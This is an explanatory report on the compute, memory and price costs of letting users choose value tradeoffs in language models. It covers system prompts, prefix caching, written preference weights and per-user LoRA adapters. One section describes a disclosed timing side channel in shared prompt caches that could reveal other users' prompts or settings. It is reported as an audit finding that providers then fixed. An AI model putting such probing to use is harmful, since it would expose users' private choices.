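# The inference-time cost of letting users choose their own value tradeoffs

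## Value tradeoffs and what it costs to generate text

A value tradeoff is a choice of how much weight an AI model's answers give to aims that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or bluntness and tact. A company that runs a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT) can make that choice once for everybody or let each user make it. Letting each user choose adds some training cost in advance, but much of the added cost is inference cost, meaning the memory, computing and waiting time needed to produce each answer.

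Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model to follow stated weights and then asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, moose and bear, and called hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." With an even split, it listed animals and added a reminder to check local laws and get a licence. Only the short line of text stating the weights changed between these answers. A hunter would find the refusal useless, but a company running a homework helper for ten-year-olds might well prefer it.

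The weights form a preference vector, which is a list of numbers, one for each aim, that usually sum to one. In the hunting example, the vector (0, 1) puts no weight on harmlessness and all of it on helpfulness. When the sum is fixed, raising one weight means lowering another. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses the same form for bluntness and tact. It models feedback on somebody's work with a weight of φ on how accurately a remark conveys the speaker's opinion and 1 − φ on how favourable a verdict the listener takes away.

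### The combined objective

To train or steer a model toward a given vector, researchers turn each aim into a score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to rate replies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine a weighted sum of such scores with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With α for the weights, the objective is

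$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the request and y a reply. π is the customized model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply, and π_base is the base model that every customization starts from. There are k aims; r_i scores the reply on aim i, and α_i is the user's weight on that aim. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over replies drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the customized model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect, and maximizing their scores without it produces worse text.

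This problem has an exact solution, which Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, use as the starting point for steering a model without retraining it:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The ideal customized model is the base model with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its weighted score, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the base model is equally likely to list the animals or to refuse, the list scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores the reverse. With 80 percent of the weight on harmlessness and β at 0.5, the probability of a refusal is 77 percent. Swapping the weights lowers it to 23 percent. Reducing β to 0.1 weakens the penalty for drifting from the base model, so putting 80 percent of the weight on harmlessness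 then makes the probability of a refusal 99.8 percent. Real models have too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z(x), so practical methods have to approximate this formula token by token or train toward it.

As the vector changes, the best achievable result moves along the Pareto front, the set of results in which no aim can improve without another getting worse. For some pairs of aims, this front is short. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two aims favour different replies in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies in 2.7 percent of reply pairs, and training improved both aims at every weight they tried. For helpfulness and concision, the figure was 77 percent, and in the main runs no weight improved both. On a second dataset, with ratings from an AI model, aims that rarely conflicted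 did not reliably improve together, partly because long and repetitive answers distorted the scores. The human-rated results still suggest that users have more to gain from a setting for length than from one for correctness.

### Why one averaged model falls short

Averaging everyone's preferences and serving one model takes the least compute. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that if 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like caveats, training on the pooled ratings favours directness and produces a model that suits the 40 percent badly.

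Besides favouring the majority, pooling users' preferences can rank first the option with the lowest average value. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups who read summaries. The first group gets a value of 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. For the second group, the values of long and short are reversed. The third gets 1 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Under the standard model of how people choose between two options, medium beats short in 50.3 percent of pooled comparisons and beats long just as often, so direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, ranks medium first. Yet medium has an average value of 1, compared with 1.33 for either long or short. If each group got its favourite, the average would be 3.

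The numbers are invented and the pooled margin is tiny, but the same pattern appears in real data. In a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people about buying an electric car, Shirali and colleagues found that the top answer in the pooled ranking was only the second or third choice of each political group.

They also name cases where a single model is the right choice. A provider may have no way of knowing which group a user belongs to, or a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than taste. Gârbacea, who argues strongly for personalization, would still keep universal safety constraints. Within those limits, users would have steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a perspective that the user picks. This differs from Overton pluralism, which lays out the range of reasonable views, and distributional pluralism, which matches the spread of views in a population.

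### How a model generates text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Both stages take about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those parameters.

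Arithmetic is often the smaller worry. Before a chip can multiply by a weight it has to fetch that weight from memory, and during decode it must fetch all of them again for every step. Providers therefore batch: they advance many users' answers by one token together, so that a single reading of the weights serves everyone in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one decode step on a single chip as

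$$t=\max\left(\frac{pN}{M},\;\frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's operations per second. The larger term wins because the chip can read and calculate at the same time.

For its H100 chip, NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros; ordinary dense weights get half of it, about 989 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes. Put those numbers into the formula, along with the rent of 2 dollars an hour that Erdil assumes, and the result is:

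| Requests in batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Time per step | GPU time per token | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 2.65 dollars |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 0.52 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.15 ms | 8 cents |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.016 ms | 0.9 cents |
| 600 | 4.8 ms | 9.7 ms | 9.7 ms | 0.016 ms | 0.9 cents |

When a chip serves only one user, it spends 4.8 milliseconds reading the model's weights from memory and 0.016 milliseconds on arithmetic for each token, a ratio of about 300 to 1. Adding users adds almost no time until the batch reaches 295, where the two times are equal. Beyond that, each added user makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per user.

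These figures assume ideal conditions and short conversations, and they leave out the traffic between chips and a good deal of overhead. Erdil extends the model to include delays between chips, and the fastest ordinary GPU services for two Llama 3 models ran within about a factor of two of the maximum speed this version predicts. The dollar amounts will go out of date much faster than the ratios. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about 9 cents per million tokens on the H100 and 2 cents on the newer B200.

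Prefill differs from decode because the chip processes all the input tokens together and reuses each weight many times. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies prefill as limited by computation and decode as limited by memory. On the same ideal H100, a 1,000-token request takes about 16 milliseconds to read, while a 200-token answer in a small batch takes nearly a second to write. An extra paragraph of instructions therefore adds little delay, at least when the model first reads it.

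For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses to process all later tokens. The KV cache stores them so that the model need not reprocess the whole conversation at each step. A worked exercise in *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* puts the cache at 324 kilobytes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, or about 2.7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The weights take another 140 gigabytes, so sixteen of Google's TPU v5e chips have room for 43 such conversations, far below the exercise's target of 240.

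Batching does not reduce the cache reads per request, because each request has its own cache. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) notes that cache traffic grows with both batch size and context length. With 53 of those 8,000-token conversations running at once, the chips would read as many bytes of cache as of weights at every step.

### Five costs of customization

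Any method of serving individual tradeoffs requires up to five kinds of extra work or computation. The first is one-off setup, which the provider does before the first customized answer. It can be as little as writing a paragraph. At the other extreme, a provider trains a full model for every vector. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU-hours to train eleven versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each of eleven tradeoffs between two aims. A twelfth tradeoff would have needed another training run.

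Storage per user has a similarly wide range, from a few numbers for a preference vector to 16 gigabytes for a private copy of the 8-billion-parameter model.

Generating a token takes extra computation when something runs alongside the base model. Running a 1-billion-parameter model alongside an 8-billion-parameter one, for example, adds an eighth to the arithmetic. A provider may train more models than it runs for each token, so Lin and colleagues count trained models and running models separately. With k aims, a provider might train k models and average their weights into one, which takes no more computation to run than any other single model of that size. Or it might keep all k models and combine their predictions, which requires running all k for every token.

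Users notice extra delay, which does not always grow with the amount of computation. Running two models in parallel on separate chips doubles the arithmetic but adds little waiting. Fetching a user's files from slow storage can delay the first word even though it involves almost no arithmetic.

The cost of no longer sharing weights across requests is the easiest to overlook, because a count of operations does not include it. The low prices in the table depend on all 295 requests using the same weights. If each of those users had a separately trained copy of the model, every copy would run with a batch size of one, and GPU time per token would rise almost 300-fold even though the arithmetic per token stayed the same.

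Letting users choose their own tradeoffs can also reduce cache sharing between requests. Serving software often keeps the KV cache of a finished request in memory for later use, as *FlashAccel* (2026) describes, and prefix caching lets a new request reuse the part of that cache that covers identical opening text. If the input starts with text specific to one user, the cache for everything after it can't be reused for other users. Changing the model's weights generally prevents reuse as well, because different weights produce different keys and values from the same words.

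### Adapters and the other methods

Much of the research on customization tries to get the effect of a private model without storing one. The standard tool is the adapter, and in particular low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices, so that the layer becomes

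$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed scale.) The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give the count of new parameters as (m + n)r, in place of the mn that full retraining would change. Take a square layer with m and n both 4,096. W has 16.8 million parameters. An adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. Across a whole model, adapters often come to 1 or 2 percent of the total, which for the 8-billion-parameter model means 160 to 320 megabytes.

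A provider can add BA into W beforehand, and the model then runs exactly as fast as it did without the adapter. However, the merged weights suit only one tradeoff, so users with other adapters cannot share them. The provider can instead keep the adapter separate, do the large multiplication by W once for the whole batch, and then add each user's small correction. This adds some arithmetic but preserves the shared reading of W.

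Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort customization methods by whether they act during training or during generation. For a question about cost it is more useful to sort them by what the provider has to store and run, which gives five groups:

- A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave, including which aims to favour.
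- A per-user adapter is a LoRA that the provider trains for one person and applies whenever that person sends a request.
- Shared adapters are a small collection that serves many people, with each user getting one of them or a blend.
- Guided decoding changes the probabilities of the next token using scores from a guide model, while the related technique of activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state.
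- Model fusion combines several trained models, either by averaging their weights (merging) or by combining their next-token predictions (output mixing).

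## System prompts and written preferences

A provider can give each user a different tradeoff without changing the base model by adding the user's preference to the input. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two ways for ChatGPT users to supply this text. They can write custom instructions in a settings menu, for example that they are finance managers and want concise replies, and these apply to new conversations until the user changes them. They can also use memory, which stores details they ask ChatGPT to remember and, if they leave the option on, draws on recent conversations. Other users pick a preset, a block of instructions that the provider wrote in advance, like ChatGPT's ready-made personalities.

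### From a settings menu to the next token

Suppose a user saves the preference "Point out my mistakes directly and skip the reassurance," then asks for comments on an essay. The provider's software puts that sentence near the start of the input, after the provider's own instructions and before the user's request. During prefill, the sentence's keys and values are stored in the KV cache.

The sentence then affects every token of the reply through attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens. For each new token, the model computes a query q and compares it with the key of every earlier token:

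$$o=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here k_j and v_j are the stored key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. a_j is the share of attention that token j receives, and o is the result the model passes to its next calculation. If the words "skip the reassurance" receive a large share as the model begins its verdict on the essay, their values can make "wonderful" a less likely next word.

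The attention shares sum to one, so more attention to the rest of the conversation leaves less for a saved preference. A 500-token profile makes up half of the first 1,000 tokens but 1 percent of a 50,000-token conversation. Training can teach a model to keep giving its instructions a large share, so the formula doesn't prove that preferences fade, but it is a good reason to test long conversations separately from short ones.

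Requests with different prompts can share a batch because the preferences are in the input and the weights are the same for every user. If 32 users with different profiles share a batch, the server still reads the weights only once per step.

### How much memory a profile takes

Take an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are the units that store a key and a value for every token, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers at two bytes apiece. The cache for one token is therefore

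$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=128\ \text{KiB}$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A 500-token profile needs 62.5 MiB, or about 66 million bytes. The text itself takes up only about 2 kilobytes, so the cache is more than 30,000 times as large as the words it came from.

A provider can delete the cache after each conversation and keep only the text. On the ideal H100 chip from the previous section, rebuilding the cache takes about 8 milliseconds. For a million users, storing every cache would take 66 terabytes, while the text would fit in 2 gigabytes.

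While the model is answering, the cache has to be in the GPU's memory either way, and the GPU rereads it for every token, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds per token for each request. In a batch of 32, the profiles together add 0.6 milliseconds to a 4.8-millisecond step, or 13 percent. Over a 200-token answer, one profile uses about 12 milliseconds of GPU time, 8 for prefill and 4 for rereading the cache. If the GPU rents for 2 dollars an hour, that costs about 7 dollars per million answers.

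### Prefix caching

Prefix caching removes most of the prefill work, but only for text that comes first and matches exactly. Imagine a writing app with 5,000 tokens of shared instructions and reference material, followed by the user's 500-token profile and then the question. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a procedure that would work like this:

1. The first user's request arrives. The server processes all of it and saves the keys and values up to a breakpoint, a marker that the app's developer has placed after the shared instructions.
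2. A second user's request arrives. The server computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the text up to the breakpoint and finds that it matches the saved entry.
3. The server loads the saved keys and values and processes only the second user's profile and question.
4. If the developer has put another breakpoint after the profile, the second user's next message can reuse the cache for the profile as well. Other users can't, unless their profiles are identical.

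The order matters because attention makes a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it in every layer above the first. A paragraph of safety instructions therefore has different keys and values after one user's profile than after another's. If the writing app put the profile first, the keys and values computed for its 5,000 shared tokens could not be reused for other users. OpenAI advises developers to move user-specific text to the end of their instructions or into later messages.

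Even when the shared instructions come before the user's profile, users may not share a cache entry. The server saves an entry only at a breakpoint, so a single breakpoint after the profile creates one entry that covers both the instructions and the profile. The next user has a different profile, so their request doesn't match that entry, even though the first 5,000 tokens are the same. Matches also have to be exact to the byte, according to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*.

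A cache can be reused only when the text matches exactly, so caching works better when users choose from a menu than when they write free text. If an app offers three settings with five positions each and always words each position the same way, it has only 125 possible profiles. At 500 tokens each, the caches for all of them would take about 8 gigabytes, which fits on an H100 beside the model. When users write their own profiles, hardly any two will match.

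Popular text also stays in the cache longer. Anthropic keeps an entry for 5 minutes by default and resets that period at no charge whenever a request uses the entry. A preset with a steady stream of users therefore stays cached, while the profile of somebody who asks one question an hour expires before the next question. Even a preset may be computed more than once. OpenAI stores caches on individual machines, so each machine has to compute the preset separately.

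### What providers charge

The table gives standard prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's caching guide, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Writing to the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 (lasts 5 minutes) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 (lasts 5 minutes) |
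| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 10.00 (lasts 30 minutes) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 (lasts 30 minutes) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | storage at 0.50 per hour |

On GPT-6.2 Astra, the writing app's 5,000 shared tokens cost 0.2 cents once they are cached, and a new user's 500-token profile costs 0.4 cents at the ordinary rate, for a total of 0.6 cents before the question and the answer. If the profile comes before the shared tokens, all 5,500 tokens are charged at the ordinary rate and cost 4.4 cents, about seven times as much.

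Private profiles can be cheap too, if their owners send messages close together. If one user sends ten messages in quick succession, the app can write the profile to the cache once and read it nine times, for 0.7 cents instead of 4. If a user sends six messages two hours apart, each would need a new 30-minute write, which costs 25 percent more than not caching. OpenAI also sells a 12-hour write at 2.5 times the ordinary input price, which would cut the bill for those six messages by more than half.

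Google charges for storage by the hour instead. At its current rates, storing text of any length in the cache pays off if somebody reuses it at least once every 81 minutes. Input and storage prices both double on January 1, 2027, so the interval will stay the same.

Short profiles may also fall below the minimum length for caching, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's newest. A 500-token profile is too short for either on its own, but it can still be cached as part of a longer opening, as in the writing app. OpenAI suggests padding short openings with useful instructions or examples. For ten requests on GPT-6.2 Astra, expanding a 500-token opening to 1,024 tokens would lower the opening's total cost by about 65 percent. But the chip would have to read about twice as much cached data from the opening for each token of the answers.

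Prices are at best a rough guide to cost. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) announced a 50 percent discount on cached input, but the discount is now 95 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5 percent on Claude Fable 5.2. Caching reduces latency less than it reduces the bill. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises reductions for long prompts of up to about 97 percent in cost and about 60 percent in latency.

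### Shared caches can leak

A cached prompt gets a faster response, and anyone who times the responses can notice the difference. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95 percent. They measured the time to the first token of the response and compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts.

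Eight providers were caching prompts, and seven shared a cache between unrelated customers. An attacker could in principle send a guess at another customer's prompt and learn from a quick reply that someone else had recently sent the same opening. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organization, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After Gu and colleagues disclosed the problem, at least five providers made changes. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep different organizations' caches separate.

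That separation doesn't protect two users of the same app from each other, since the app counts as one organization. Profiles from a settings menu are especially easy to guess. In an app for a small workplace, learning that a colleague has chosen the settings for a particular religion or political outlook could do real harm. OpenAI lets developers give each customer a separate cache key to help prevent this kind of probing, but customers then share less of the cache. On GPT-6.2 Astra, writing the app's 5,000 shared tokens to the cache would cost 5 cents on the first request under each key, compared with 0.2 cents for a cached read.

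### How far prompts shift a model's values

A prompt that takes little compute is of little use if it changes only the model's tone. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested prompts on both tone and values. Their baseline prompt described a persona, such as a country or a political affiliation, with an instruction to answer accordingly. The other prompts added examples of what that persona would say.

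The examples came from two sources. Some carried real labels, such as the most common answer among the people in a survey. For the others, a language model inferred the labels without human help, by searching for the set of answers that best predicted one another. The idea is that somebody's view on taxes says something about their likely view on welfare. With Llama-3.1-70B as the model, the results were:

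| Test | What the model had to match | Inferred examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | A country's most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | The views of Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | A preferred style, such as concise or empathetic | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | A political group's views, in open-ended answers | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

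Both kinds of example did significantly better than the bare description on all four tests, so prompts can change opinions as well as style. OvertonBench is the closest to ordinary use because the model writes free text. An AI judge scores that text, and its ratings have a 0.88 correlation with human ratings.

Consistency among the examples mattered a great deal. Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels that were as accurate as the inferred ones but less consistent with each other. With these labels, accuracy on the two opinion surveys fell by roughly eight points, which on GlobalOpinionQA eliminated the gain over a bare description. This could be a problem for people who hold unusual combinations of views. Democrats and Republicans gained significantly from the inferred examples, while Independents did not. Turkey and Jordan gained a lot, Nigeria and Russia showed no significant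 gain, and accuracy for Brazil fell.

Matching a user's style seems to take a less capable model than matching their values. In each of the three model families tested, the smaller model gained more than the larger one on Persona-Tailoring. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter model gained as much from inferred examples as from real ones, and most of the others gained half to two-thirds as much. The weakest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with inferred examples than with none on three of the four tests.

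Examples take up more memory than a description. Thirty examples of 50 tokens each would need a 188 MiB cache, three times as much as the 500-token profile. But if the examples represent a group, prefix caching can let all its members share one cached copy.

These tests measure whether a model can take a group's side, but not whether it can distinguish a 60/40 balance between two aims from a 70/30 one, or whether it follows the prompt as closely in the twentieth answer of a conversation as in the first. An instruction to be "70 percent blunt" has no fixed meaning for a model that has never learned a scale for bluntness.

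### Writing the weights as numbers

Training can supply such a scale. The model in Lee and colleagues' hunting example had learned to read a preference vector from a line of text, and two methods from 2024 train models to do much the same. Rewards-in-Context takes replies that reward models have scored, writes each reply's scores into the prompt, and trains the model to produce that reply. The model learns what an answer with high helpfulness and middling harmlessness looks like, and a user can request one by changing the numbers.

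Users think in terms of weights, but the model takes scores as input. If two aims conflict, a request for top scores on both may resemble nothing in the training data. Rewards-in-Context therefore has to convert the user's weights into scores that a reply could plausibly achieve.

Directional preference alignment avoids the conversion by putting the weights directly in the prompt. The weights form a direction in the space of possible scores, and their squares sum to one, so equal weights on two aims are about 0.71 each. For a given direction, the method samples several replies, keeps those with the highest weighted score and trains the model on them. It has been used to trade helpfulness against verbosity.

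Putting a user's preference weights in the prompt adds about as little compute and memory at inference time as any form of customization. The provider stores a few numbers per user, and a 20-token line of preference weights needs a 2.5 MiB cache and a third of a millisecond of prefill. All users still share the same model weights, so batching works as before. Most of the work moves to training, which produces a single model for all the tradeoffs. Training also fixes which aims users can adjust. If users later ask for a humour setting, the provider has to collect scores for humour and train again.

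Written preferences are more flexible than a numerical scale. Xie and colleagues describe models that learn from synthetic examples to follow whatever values a user writes in the system prompt. Users can include aims that nobody listed in advance, but they lose the numerical scale. Xie and colleagues also point out that training data with a wide enough range of personas is hard to collect.

### Rewriting and shortening prompts

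Another approach leaves the main model unchanged and uses a small model to improve the user's request before the main model receives it. For *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. To make the training data, they used GPT-4 to rewrite 10,000 requests step by step. Each step applied one principle, such as adding background, making the tone more polite or telling the model to decline offensive content. An 8-billion-parameter model answered each version three times, and a reward model scored the answers. They then trained P-Aligner to prefer the best version of each request over the worst.

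The rewriting had a large effect on some models. On 200 requests from the Dolly test set, GPT-4-turbo's answers beat those of GPT-4o 4.5 percent of the time with the original wording and 68.5 percent of the time with P-Aligner's. Gains were smaller on ArenaHard, a test whose requests are already clear and specific. These are old models, and newer ones may need less help with a vague request.

P-Aligner took 108 milliseconds per request. Running the step-by-step search at request time took 5,300 milliseconds with GPT-4 as the rewriter and 3,920 with a small local model. A delay of 108 milliseconds is modest for an answer that takes a second to write, and Song and colleagues found that the relative overhead shrank as they submitted more requests together. Prefix caching still works if the rewriter changes only the latest question, since everything before it stays the same.

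P-Aligner, however, is an incomplete way to serve different values, because it pushes every request toward the same general principles and has no input for a user's own weights. Some of the principles serve opposing aims. For example, adding refusal instructions favours caution, while asking for more detail favours helpfulness. A provider could plausibly train a rewriter to choose between them according to a preference vector, with little extra computation per request.

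Long profiles, by contrast, need to be shortened. Xie and colleagues list limited context length and extra computation among the main drawbacks of prompting with complex user profiles. A model can summarize the profile or delete its least informative words. Cutting 500 tokens to 100 reduces the cache from 62.5 to 12.5 MiB, but risks losing the one detail the user cared about. Shortening the conversation itself can also create extra work. When OpenAI's software replaces earlier messages with a compact version, the text no longer matches the saved opening, so the model may have to process much of it again on the next request.

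A soft prompt compresses preferences further by replacing words with a short series of vectors, which a provider trains and feeds to the model in place of tokens. Twenty vectors need 2.5 MiB of cache, the same as a 20-token line of weights, and they can encode habits that a user would struggle to describe. Xie and colleagues class soft prompts with methods that keep separate parameters for each user, since someone has to train the vectors on that user's feedback. The user can't read or edit the vectors, and they work only with the model they were trained for.

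## A separate adapter for each user

Like a soft prompt, a per-user adapter stores what a provider has learned about one person as trained numbers instead of words. The numbers go into the model's layers rather than its input, so they take up no room in the conversation. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, called this approach One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT, short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training a small set of weights. Researchers still compare newer methods with OPPU, so it is a good example for tracing a private adapter from the user's first records to the finished answer.

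### Collecting data and training

Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested OPPU on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as tagging films, predicting a reviewer's star ratings and writing headlines in a journalist's style. They picked the most active users, whose histories averaged 56 records for film tags and 960 for product ratings. They first trained Llama-2-7B on other people's records so that it could do the task at all. Then they froze it and trained one adapter per user:

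$$\Delta_u=\arg\min_{\Delta}\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in H_u}\log p_{W+\Delta}(y\mid x)$$

H_u is user u's history of inputs x and the outputs y that the user wrote or chose. W is the frozen weights, and Δ is the adapter. Training makes the model more likely to produce those outputs. Unlike the combined objective at the start of the report, this formula has no scores for helpfulness, harmlessness or any other aim, so the adapter can learn a value tradeoff only if the user's history reflects it.

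On a server with three A6000 GPUs, training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the task, or between 7 seconds and 7 minutes per user. At that rate, the same server would need between 83 days and almost 14 years for a million users. The jobs are independent, so a provider can spread them over many machines. But the total training time still grows with every new user, whereas a model that takes preference weights in its prompt needs training only once.

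The benefit of the training depends on the task. Sui, Malla and colleagues replicated OPPU with the same base model in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026). Private adapters raised accuracy on film tags from 47.0 to 61.9 percent. On news categories, accuracy rose only from 78.3 to 80.1 percent, even though users had an average of 220 records each. With a single record per user, it was 79.3 percent.

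Adapters also go out of date. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divided the histories of 100 product reviewers into five consecutive periods. Between the first period and the last, the reviewers' wording, sentiment and ratings changed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as they varied between random samples of the same person's reviews. Some of this change may reflect different products rather than new tastes. *SPRInG* retrains each adapter only on the new records that the adapter predicts badly, which worked 8 percent better than training on all of them. A user who wants blunter answers still has to wait for new records and another training run, whereas a change to a written preference applies to the next message.

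### Storing and loading the adapter

OPPU attaches rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the ones that compute queries and values. Both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the number of parameters per user is

$$32\times 2\times(4096+4096)\times 8=4{,}194{,}304$$

This matches the 4.19 million parameters that Sui and colleagues report. At 16 bits per parameter, each user's adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes, and a million users' adapters take up 8.4 terabytes. The text of a 500-token profile is about 4,000 times smaller than an adapter, but a million adapters still fit on one large drive.

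An adapter that changes more of the model's weight matrices takes up far more space. *Aplaud* (2026) reports over 5 million parameters per layer for a version of OPPU that adapts all seven weight matrices in each layer. With 32 layers, that comes to at least 320 megabytes per user, or 320 terabytes for a million users.

Before answering, the server has to copy the user's adapter into GPU memory. If the connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, copying from the server's main memory takes about 0.2 milliseconds for an 8.4-megabyte adapter and 6.4 milliseconds for a 320-megabyte one. A server with a terabyte of main memory can hold about 119,000 of the small adapters. It would have to load any others from slower drives or other machines.

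While the model generates an answer, the small adapter needs less GPU memory than a written profile. On the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the adapter takes up as much memory as the KV cache for 64 tokens, and a 500-token profile needs about eight times as much.

### Many adapters in one batch

Servers leave private adapters unmerged so that their users can share a batch. For user u, an adapted layer with input x_u computes

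$$y_u=Wx_u+B_u(A_ux_u)$$

where A_u and B_u are the two thin matrices of that user's adapter. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built an early system for doing this with thousands of adapters. It works as follows:

1. The server keeps all adapters in main memory. While one batch is running, it looks at the waiting requests and copies the adapters they need to the GPU.
2. At each adapted layer, the GPU multiplies the inputs of the whole batch by W in one operation.
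3. A second GPU program finds each request's A_u and B_u and computes the small correction.
4. The GPU adds the corrections to the shared result and moves on to the next layer.

In theory, a rank-8 adapter adds only 0.4 percent to the multiplications for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. S-LoRA stores adapters and KV caches in one pool of equal-sized memory pages, so loading and removing adapters of different ranks doesn't leave unusable gaps.

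Sheng and colleagues compared their system with two simpler ones on a single A100 GPU. One kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter, and the other swapped adapters between batches. With Llama-7B and rank-8 adapters, the three systems completed this many requests per second:

| Adapters available | S-LoRA | Separate merged copies | Swapping between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
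| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5 percent when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000, and nearly all of that drop came before 1,000. Sheng and colleagues say throughput levels off because, past a certain point, adding adapters to the collection doesn't change how many the current batch uses.

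Decoding slows considerably when a batch uses many different adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with batches of 256 requests on an H100 running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Increasing only the number of different adapters in the batch, from 8 to 128, raised the time per decoding step from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds on one with 7 billion.

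These results are compatible with S-LoRA's plateau because the studies varied different things. Sheng and colleagues increased the number of adapters waiting in main memory, which take up space but no GPU time. Li, Wang and colleagues increased the number of distinct adapters in the running batch, each of which adds work to every step.

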